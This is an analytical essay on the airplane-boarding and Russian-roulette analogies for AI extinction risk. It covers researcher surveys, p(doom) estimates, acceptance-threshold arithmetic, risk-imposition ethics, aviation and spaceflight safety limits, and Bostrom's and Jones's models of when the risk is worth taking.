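# Airplane-boarding and Russian-roulette analogies for accepting AI catastrophe risk

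## Where the airplane and Russian-roulette comparisons come from

Two comparisons recur in public argument about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One likens accepting the risk to boarding an airplane that has a ten percent chance of crashing. The other likens AI development to Russian roulette, in which a player loads one round into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his own head and pulls the trigger. People who use these comparisons generally want AI companies to slow down or stop, or governments to make them. The numbers come largely from AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad.

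### The airplane and the 2022 survey

The airplane question reached a mass audience on March 24, 2023, when the New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns on the harms of digital products. They asked readers to imagine that half of a plane's engineers warned of a 10 percent chance of a crash that would kill everyone aboard. "Would you still board?" They wrote that technology companies were "caught in a race to put all of humanity on that plane." They wanted AI companies to face safety checks similar to those drug companies face, and to give institutions time to catch up.

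Raskin used the same image on NBC that month, and the anchor, Lester Holt, answered that he would stay at the gate. Holt then asked whether a company in the lead could really pause. Harris conceded that it was unrealistic to ask one company to pause alone. He said the companies would have to agree together, and gave the nuclear test ban treaty as the model. So two of the people who popularized the airplane comparison already knew that a single company could not opt out as easily as a passenger can.

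The engineers stand for AI researchers, and the 10 percent comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran between June and August 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17 percent), some of them partial, which is where the essay's "over 700" researchers comes from. Harari and colleagues described these people as "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", which overstates their role, because researchers can publish at these conferences without building any company's models.

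Only 162 people, far fewer than 700, answered the question whose result matches the essay (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). AI Impacts put many of its questions to random subsets of the respondents to keep the form short. These 162 gave a probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit.

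The median answer was 10 percent, meaning that at least half of the 162 respondents gave 10 percent or more and at least half gave 10 percent or less. The essay reports this correctly. But the answers varied widely. The middle half spanned 29 percentage points, and a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 20.5 percent.

Another 149 respondents were asked a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances". Their median was 5 percent, lower than the median for the narrower question about losing control of AI. This is odd, because the broader question includes the narrower outcome and so cannot have a lower probability. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, suggested that the difference might be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions and the middle of the distribution was close to the divide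 between 5 and 10 percent. AI Impacts also mentions the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general event that includes it. If Harari and colleagues had used the broader question, they would have reported that half of the engineers saw a chance of at least 5 percent.

The NBC broadcast drew on another question, which asked about the long-run outcome of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The 559 respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent. The broadcast's "nearly half" refers to the 48 percent of respondents who gave that outcome at least 10 percent. A quarter gave it zero, a group the airplane comparison leaves out.

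### Later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with researchers who had published in six venues. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers, 15 percent of those they contacted, and the results were similar to the earlier ones. The median estimate was 5 percent on the broad question (1,321 answers) and 10 percent on loss of control (661 answers). A new version that added "within the next 100 years" had a median of 5 percent (655 answers). Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

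Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the survey's extinction question, and others suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the second objection well. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5 percent, as everyone else.

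Framing effects are harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates who had seen examples of very unlikely events gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower than those of a group prompted differently. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents would shift like that, because those who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. That is reasonable, but the surveys are still much better evidence that serious worry is common among researchers than for a figure of 5 percent rather than 10 or 1.

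AI Impacts conducted the newest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 for analysis. The median answer to the broad question had doubled from 5 to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across the three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The essay's sentence about half the researchers and a 10 percent chance therefore fits this survey better than the one it described. However, researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at these venues, are probably under-represented.

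The same people disagreed about how fast AI should advance. AI Impacts asked what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent of whom named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher can think extinction is a real possibility and still worry more about something else.

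### Russian roulette

A revolver with one round in six chambers has a one in six chance of firing, or 16.7 percent, which is a good deal higher than the risk in the airplane comparison. In 2023 Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claimed in the magazine Nautilus that AI is riskier still. Their article was titled "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports Yampolskiy's own estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe as 99 percent and contrasts it with the view of Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, that the probability is effectively zero.

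The mean answer to the survey's broad question in 2023 was 16.2 percent, close to the one-in-six odds of Russian roulette, but the median was only 5 percent, or one in twenty. The philosopher Toby Ord also gives odds of one in six in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, but his figure covers every source of risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about 10 percentage points of Ord's figure to AI.

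Most people who use the roulette comparison have no exact odds in mind and are objecting to who imposes the risk. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, criticized governments for letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes Russell calling this "a total dereliction of duty". An airline passenger chooses to risk her own life, but in Russell's comparison companies endanger people who have no say, and governments allow it. Russell added that he believes the heads of the main AI companies would each like to disarm but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would take their place and investors would remove them.

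### The return of both comparisons in autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that both AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), then gave a personal estimate of a greater than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger was not speaking for the company and rated the risk from current models as low. Hubinger was worried about future systems and said that researchers had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

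Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was not unreasonable, though he acknowledged that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quoted Hinton's remark alongside the phrase "playing Russian roulette with humanity" from Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field.

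After the resignation, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put them at 10 percent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* adds that Nanda would quit if he did not think his work lowered the risk, and that Palisade admits its interviewees are not a representative sample.

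The airplane comparison reappeared within two weeks, this time from a member of the public. In *I don't want a ticket on AI Airlines!*, a letter to the editor in The Salt Lake Tribune of September 22, 2026, Kim Johnston asked who would accept a ticket for a flight with a "10%-plus" chance of a fatal crash. This was the 2023 question with Hubinger's number in place of the 2022 survey's.

Franzen (2026) did not accept the number. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* argued that an AI powerful enough to endanger humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people who misuse AI are the greater danger. The first claim is a guess about what such a system would want, and Hubinger's colleagues work on alignment because they do not think anyone can count on an AI to value humanity.

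### What a probability of catastrophe means

An airline's accident rate is a frequency, the number of crashes divided by the number of flights. Nobody can calculate such a rate for human extinction, which has never happened, so the figures that researchers give are subjective probabilities. Each expresses how strongly one person believes that something will happen, from 0 (impossible) to 100 percent (certain). Such numbers are not arbitrary, because a forecaster's record can be checked over hundreds of forecasts. About one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 10 percent should happen. A single estimate of human extinction cannot be checked this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that no "objective" probability is available but defends using the estimates to inform policy, which seems right, provided that nobody reads them like accident statistics.

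People in the field call their own estimate of the risk "p(doom)", but they do not all use the term for the same event. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) collects figures from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The table also includes other figures, such as the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, taken from *The Economics of p(doom)*.

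| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Altman | Human extinction from AI | None stated | About 2% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% (once 10%) |
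| Ord | Extinction, AI's share | By 2100 | About 10 points |
| Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction, AI's share | By 2100 | About 3 points |

The period matters as much as the percentage. If the danger is the same every year, 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year, and 10 percent over a century is about 0.1 percent a year. Hubinger and Ord give nearly the same percentage in the table, but they disagree about the risk because their estimates cover different periods.

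An estimate also depends on what the estimator expects people to do about the danger. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) expect governments and companies to fix problems as they appear, as they did with the Y2K computer bug. Someone who thinks this way will give a low estimate because they assume those fixes will happen. None of the estimates in the table was reported with the policies the estimator expected.

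Some studies do state the conditions for their estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, first under business as usual and then with "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five groups of risks stayed above 10 percent, including dangerous AI capabilities. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, which is far short of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that reused the broad AI Impacts question but added the condition that AI development continues "unimpeded". The mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Most of that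 gap may come from the audience, who had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so the effect of adding "unimpeded" is unknown.

The catastrophe probability, p, should be defined in full as the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster over a stated period and under stated policies.

Deciding whether to go ahead requires knowing the stakes as well as p, even when p is well defined. The standard way to combine them is to calculate the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet that wins 20 dollars with a probability of 90 percent and loses 100 dollars with a probability of 10 percent has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 dollars, so a person who took it many times would gain about 8 dollars a round. If the possible loss is 200 dollars, the expected value falls to −2 dollars and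 the bet is no longer worth taking, even though the chance of losing is still 10 percent.

Of the two bets, only the first is worth taking for someone who can walk away for free. If walking away costs 10 dollars, the second bet becomes the better choice, because its expected loss is only 2 dollars. The baseline is what would happen, with its own risks, if one did not take the action. A traveller who turns back at the gate has a very good baseline, since he only misses a trip, and a roulette player who puts the revolver down has an even better one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, where the action is still dangerous but the baseline is much worse.

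## The argument behind the comparisons and what it takes for granted

Written out in steps, the argument behind the airplane comparison runs as follows:

1. You would refuse a 10 percent risk of death for an ordinary benefit, such as a trip.
2. Advanced AI carries at least a 10 percent risk of killing everyone.
3. Going ahead with AI is like boarding the plane in every respect that matters.
4. So we should refuse to go ahead.

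The roulette version uses a one-in-six chance instead of 10 percent. Both versions shift from "you" in the first step to "we" in the last, and that shift causes much of the trouble with the argument.

### How large a benefit justifies the risk

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, because of the word "ordinary". But people have accepted large risks for extraordinary benefits. Apollo astronauts flew to the moon with a 1 in 10 chance of losing the crew, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026). Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could reasonably say that it is more like a moon landing than a holiday flight. The premise therefore needs a rule for how much risk a given benefit justifies.

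Let B be the benefit of a safe landing, D the loss from a crash and p the probability of a crash, and set the value of staying home at zero. The expected value of boarding is

(1 − p)B − pD.

Boarding is better than staying home when this is above zero, which means that (1 − p)B is greater than pD. Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + D), and therefore

p < B/(B + D).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the highest catastrophe probability at which going ahead is still better than declining.

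Suppose a traveller values her trip at 2,000 dollars and counts her own death as a loss of 10 million. Her threshold is 2,000/10,002,000, or about 1 in 5,000, and a 10 percent risk is about 500 times that. Even if she valued the trip a hundred times more, her threshold would be only about 2 percent.

The formula also gives the smallest benefit that would justify a known risk. A 10 percent risk is worth taking only if B is at least one ninth of D, and a one in six risk only if B is at least one fifth of D. An astronaut who values walking on the moon at more than a ninth of what he would lose by dying is not making a mistake if he accepts a 10 percent risk of death to go.

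Harari and colleagues granted that AI could help defeat cancer and solve the climate crisis, but said the height of this "skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses. Taken literally, that is wrong, because the benefits still count in proportion to the chance that the foundation holds. A better version of the argument is that D is so much larger than B that the threshold lies far below 10 percent. That is very plausible if we include all future generations in the loss, but less obvious if we count only people alive today, many of whom might be saved by AI-developed cures.

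Some philosophers doubt that expected value is the right rule for a choice like this. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that the usual defence of the rule relies on large numbers. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. A single rare event has no such average. A 0.1 percent chance of killing 50 people means fewer expected deaths than a 10 percent chance of killing one (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody can know that choosing it will lead to fewer deaths. Hansson adds that a nuclear war could never average out, however many other decisions people made by the same rule, and human extinction is an even clearer case. Decision theorists have another defence, which derives the rule from consistency conditions on a person's choices and doesn't require a long run of cases.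 So the threshold is a reasonable guide for a single choice, though a cautious person could rationally set a lower one.

### How much depends on the 10 percent

The number in the second premise comes from the surveys of AI researchers, whose answers varied widely. Individual estimates differ just as much. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists 50 percent for both Hinton and Christiano. By contrast, Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, quote the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who says "We are very far away" from such dangers and worries much more about an escaped virus. They also quote Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, who thinks that many of those who worry settled on the story more than a decade ago and have interpreted every event to fit it since. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026)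 reports how 241 AI models answered the researchers' survey question, but the models learned from human writing, so their agreement with people is little extra evidence.

The argument works at probabilities far below 10 percent, however. The traveller with a threshold of 1 in 5,000 would refuse a flight with even a 0.1 percent chance of crashing, so lowering the estimate from 10 percent to 1 percent does not answer the argument. A sceptic has to hold either that the probability is close to zero or that the benefits are far from ordinary.

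A person also doesn't have to trust the experts' numbers to act on them. Hansson gives the example of a revolver that he has checked carefully and would say he knows is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he may sensibly refuse and start talking about probabilities. His evidence is the same, but the stakes are higher, so a small chance that he made a mistake now matters. The same reasoning applies to confident assurances that AI is safe.

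### Six conditions for refusing

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that the two cases are alike. A high crash probability justifies refusing to board the plane because six other conditions also hold, any of which may not hold for AI development.

1. There is a single chooser. The passenger alone settles whether she flies. Several companies and more than one government can keep AI development going, and they are racing one another.
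2. The chooser is able to refuse. A passenger can turn back at the gate, but most people have no control over AI development, and Russell believes that even the heads of the main companies cannot stop on their own.
3. Refusing removes the whole risk. The passenger who goes home cannot die in that crash. If one developer stops, the danger from the others remains, and even a treaty that slowed everyone down would leave some residual risk.
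4. Staying behind is safe. A world without advanced AI still has diseases that AI might cure, as well as nuclear weapons and pandemics. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at 1 in 30 over a century, as Broad and Metz report.
5. The choice comes only once. Developers decide again with every new model, which gives them a chance to learn from the last one but also means that they may run the risk many times.
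6. The chooser is the one at risk. An AI company, as Russell complained, gambles with everyone's life.

Only some of these differences favour going ahead. If rivals will continue anyway, or if staying behind is dangerous, refusing to go ahead with AI achieves less than refusing to board a plane. But the last difference makes going ahead harder to justify, because a person who may risk her own life on a whim may not do the same with her neighbours' lives.

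Harari and colleagues were aware of some of this in 2023. They mentioned the race between companies and addressed their appeal to world leaders, not to any one firm. They wanted development to proceed at "whatever speed enables us to get this right", which is closer to keeping a plane on the ground for inspection than to cancelling the flight. They also answered the objection that the West would lose to China if it slowed down, by arguing that deploying uncontrolled AI could itself make the West lose. That reply may persuade a government that cares only about winning, but it gives no reason to think that a rival would slow down too.

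The essay makes most sense as advice to society. The chooser is then humanity, acting through its governments, and since everyone is aboard, the chooser and those at risk are the same people. This brings the comparison much closer to meeting the first and last conditions on the list. But it also makes it harder to say that refusal is available, because no single government could refuse on humanity's behalf. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how states might refuse together. They would halt advances in AI before any system could automate AI research, and keep the halt in place until superintelligence could be developed safely. This would be harder than walking away from the gate, because states would have to reach an agreement and then enforce it.

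### Risking other people's lives

When developers gain from a technology and strangers bear most of its risk, the highest risk the developers would accept is a very poor guide to what is acceptable for everyone. A developer might count his own death as a loss of $10 million and value success at $90 million. If he considers only himself, he would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 90/(90 + 10), or 90 percent. If he counts the deaths of all eight billion people at the same rate, and nobody else gains anything, his threshold drops to about one in 900 million. Other people would gain from AI too, perhaps enormously, so the right figure lies in between. But the example shows why it is little comfort that the heads of AI companies would die along with everyone else.

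Adding up everyone's gains and losses, the standard method of risk analysis, would correct the developer's sums. Hansson thinks this method still ignores who takes a risk, who imposes it and who agreed to it, so a large enough benefit to some people can justify almost any danger to others. He imagines a gas leak in a factory that only one repairman can fix. If the managers send him in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 10. The standard method requires sending the repairman, but Hansson argues that a rational manager could refuse, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

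Hansson therefore starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. The consent objection to AI development follows from this right. Nobody asked the world's population whether it would accept a 10 percent chance of extinction, and a company that imposes such a chance wrongs people even if the catastrophe never comes. On this view, calculating that the total benefits are larger does not answer the objection, just as it would not in the repairman's case.

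The usual reply is that every large technology puts people at risk without asking them. Driving through a town slightly raises the chance that a stranger there will die, and heating a house with coal adds to the neighbours' health risks. Hansson writes that giving each person a veto would result in "a society of stalemates", a difficulty philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, likewise finds that an unqualified right against risk would have entirely implausible consequences in a modern society.

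*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid the problem. One is a threshold below which imposing a risk violates nobody's rights. The other lets people infringe the right but requires them to pay compensation. Both face serious practical difficulties, and the paper concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies. Compensation can't address extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

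The threshold is more promising, because one can know that a risk is too high without knowing the exact limit. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for the lowest lethal risk that should concern regulators are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He is describing what people accept, which need not be what they ought to accept. Still, 10 percent is a thousand times higher than 1 in 10,000. The reply about cars and coal refutes an absolute right against risk, but it doesn't show that developers may impose a risk this large.

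Hansson asks when the right can be overridden, and he reaches his answer by revising a series of rules. Requiring only that the total benefits outweigh the risk would leave the repairman unprotected. Requiring each risk to benefit everyone exposed to it would ban driving, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car trip. He then allows people to trade risks. I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way, and a factory may expose its neighbours to fumes because they use the products of another factory that pollutes somewhere else. Such a system could still give one class nearly all the benefits and another nearly all the dangerous jobs, so Hansson's final rule allows a person to be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

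AI development does badly on this test at a catastrophe probability of 10 percent. Drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another, but a handful of companies impose the risk from AI on billions of people who cannot impose a comparable risk in return. The benefits could make up for this if they were large and widely shared. By the threshold formula, each person would need a benefit worth at least a ninth of what she stands to lose. A patient whose only hope is a cure that AI might find could well get that much, but a healthy child might not. AI development could pass the test if the catastrophe probability were much lower and the gains were fairly divided.

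The consent objection can also be raised against a halt in AI development. Nobody asked that patient whether she would accept a halt, and she might die because of one. As Hansson notes, actual consent is not much use as a criterion when every option carries a risk and everyone claims a right to be free of the risks that others want to impose. It gives a clear answer only when one option is safe for everybody, so the consent objection depends in part on whether a halt is safe.

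### The risks that safety standards allow

Critics of the AI companies often compare the companies' risk estimates with the standards in aviation and spaceflight. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on certifying airliners, covers "catastrophic" failure conditions, meaning those that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The manufacturer has to show that no single failure can cause such a condition and that each one is "extremely improbable", which is a probability of around one in a billion or less per flight hour. The FAA treats this number as a supplement to engineering judgment, and a design that meets it may still fail certification.

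The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from dividing an overall target, less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, among an assumed 100 potentially fatal conditions. At the overall target rate, someone who flew 100 hours a year for ten years would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in such an accident. Hubinger's ten-year estimate for AI is more than a thousand times higher.

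Spaceflight standards are much looser. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a NASA limit of 1 in 270 on the chance that a crewed launch kills the crew, and notes that even this applies only to volunteers. The figure is real, but it counts permanent disability as well as death. It also covers a whole 210-day mission to the International Space Station, not just the launch, as *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements* explains. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* gives a separate limit of 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry.

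NASA did not apply the limit consistently either. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that NASA's contracts with Boeing and SpaceX required a limit of 1 in 270, while the agency's threshold for certifying the spacecraft was 1 in 150. The program's chief safety officer planned to use 1 in 200. NASA officials also disagreed about which model of orbital debris to use and whether to count inspections in orbit, and these choices could determine whether a spacecraft passed. NASA later told GAO that both companies had met the contract requirement. If engineers can disagree this much about a spacecraft whose parts they can test, a limit on the probability of AI catastrophe would be far harder to check.

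| People at risk | Activity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | One flight hour, all aircraft systems | Target: 1 in 10 million |
| Any one member of the public | One rocket launch | Limit: 1 in a million |
| Space station crews | A 210-day mission | Contract limit: 1 in 270 |
| Space shuttle crews | One flight | Actual: 1 in 70 |
| Artemis crews | One of the first two moon landing missions | Threshold: 1 in 30 |
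| Apollo crews | One mission | 1 in 10 |

NASA accepts a risk nine times higher for its planned Artemis moon landings than for trips to the space station, as one would expect from the threshold formula if a moon landing is worth more. Consent seems to matter as well, since it is hard to find a safety standard that allows strangers to bear more risk than volunteers. The astronauts on the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Dragon told SpaceNews that they understood and accepted the risks, though they did not think a single number could express them. People who live near a launch site have not consented, and US regulations in eCFR's *Safety criteria* limit each one's chance of becoming a casualty to one in a million per launch. That is about 3,700 times stricter than the limit for station crews. Consent is probably not the whole reason for the difference, since bystanders also get much less out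 of a launch than the crew does.

The closest precedent for AI comes from the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to the material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the probability was higher than 3 in a million, even though the United States was racing Nazi Germany to build the bomb and might then lose. But he and his colleagues could calculate the probability from known physics, which nobody can do for AI, and his resignation alone would not have stopped the project.

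A footnote in the same material complicates the appeal to aviation. Air travel in the United States is now so safe, with about one fatal accident in 20 million flight hours, that looser rules on pilot training and spare fuel might save lives overall. Cheaper tickets would persuade some people to fly instead of driving, and driving is more dangerous. How safe a plane should be therefore depends partly on what its passengers would do if they didn't fly.

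## Whether refusing is safe: the risks of not building advanced AI

An airline passenger who stays behind is safe, but humanity would still face disease, old age, war and pandemics without advanced AI. How much AI risk it makes sense to accept depends on how bad these dangers are and how much AI would reduce them.

### Surgery instead of roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases his surgery comparison on a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. Bypass surgery might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. A 10 percent risk of dying in surgery would be a poor reason for him to refuse.

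Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse aging.

That is true of each person now alive, but not of humanity, which has survived the death of every earlier generation. Only an existential catastrophe could end the species, and Toby Ord's estimates imply about a 7 percent risk of one this century from causes other than AI. Even if superintelligence removed all those other dangers, accepting a 10 percent risk to get it would lower humanity's chance of surviving the century. Over several centuries, accepting that risk could improve humanity's chances, because the other dangers would otherwise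 continue and a successful superintelligence might end them for good.

The surgery comparison is therefore much stronger for individuals than for the species. Bostrom knows this and says he is taking a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the "impersonal" perspective, which also counts everyone who might live later, for another paper.

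### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left to live, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30).

With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone whose risk never rose above that would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

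(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that p must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The acceptance threshold from the airplane argument, B/(B + D), gives the same answer. The benefit B is 1,360 extra years, the loss D is the 40 years a person has anyway, and 1,360/1,400 is 97 percent.

The general version allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. A person whose yearly risk stays at m lives 1/m more years on average, so launching is better when (1 − p)q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. Rearranging gives

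p < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

The threshold would be 98.6 percent if life after the launch were twice as good as life now, and 99.7 percent if it were ten times as good.

These numbers depend on an enormous gain in lifespan, so Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years. A successful launch then means 60 years of life instead of 40, and if the quality of life stays the same, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or one third. It rises to two thirds if life becomes twice as good and to 93 percent if it becomes ten times as good.

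The argument is more convincing with the smaller gain than with the 1,400 years. For someone with 40 years left, the same formula makes a 10 percent risk of death worth taking if success would add about four and a half years, and a one-in-six risk worth taking if it would add eight. A reader who finds near-immortality absurd may still find it plausible that a superintelligence could add five years to the average life.

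However, the simple model counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. It therefore rates a coin flip between doubling your remaining lifespan and dying immediately as no worse than not flipping, though Bostrom himself says few people would accept that bet. His later models discount the future, usually by 3 percent a year. At that rate, even an endless life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The threshold for the 1,400-year life falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent, and raising the 1,400 years to a billion would add less than two points. The threshold for the 20-year gain falls from 33 percent to about 15 percent. At equal quality of life, a 10 percent risk is therefore still acceptable in both cases, but for the 20-year gain it is only about 5 points below the threshold.

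Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 percent risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading. The number means only that life expectancy would go up under the assumptions he chose.

### Extra wealth and extra years

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked when a society should risk extinction for faster economic growth. In his first model, from the 2023 working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how long to keep using it.

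The answer depends on utility, economists' measure of how much a person benefits from a given level of consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Jones finds that if AI has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, a society with logarithmic utility should run it for 40 years. Consumption would be 55 times higher by the end, and the chance that AI had killed everyone by then would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. The result is sensitive to the risk estimate. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the same society should never turn the AI on.

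Jones's second model is closer to a plane flight, because the whole risk comes at the moment people adopt the technology. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting for three kinds of success. Risk aversion is the parameter economists write as γ (gamma), and a value of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility.

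| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) said that the cutoff in the first column falls to "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3. In the paper, that is true only when γ is 3, and the cutoff is nearly 5 percent when γ is 2. Either way, a 10 percent probability of catastrophe is far higher than growth alone would justify.

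Another coin flip illustrates what the values of γ mean. Suppose heads would double your consumption for the rest of your life and tails would cut it. You would accept a cut of up to half if your γ were 1, a third if it were 2, and about a quarter if it were 3. None of these attitudes is strange, yet the highest extinction risk worth accepting for faster growth is 18 times larger when γ is 1 than when it is 3.

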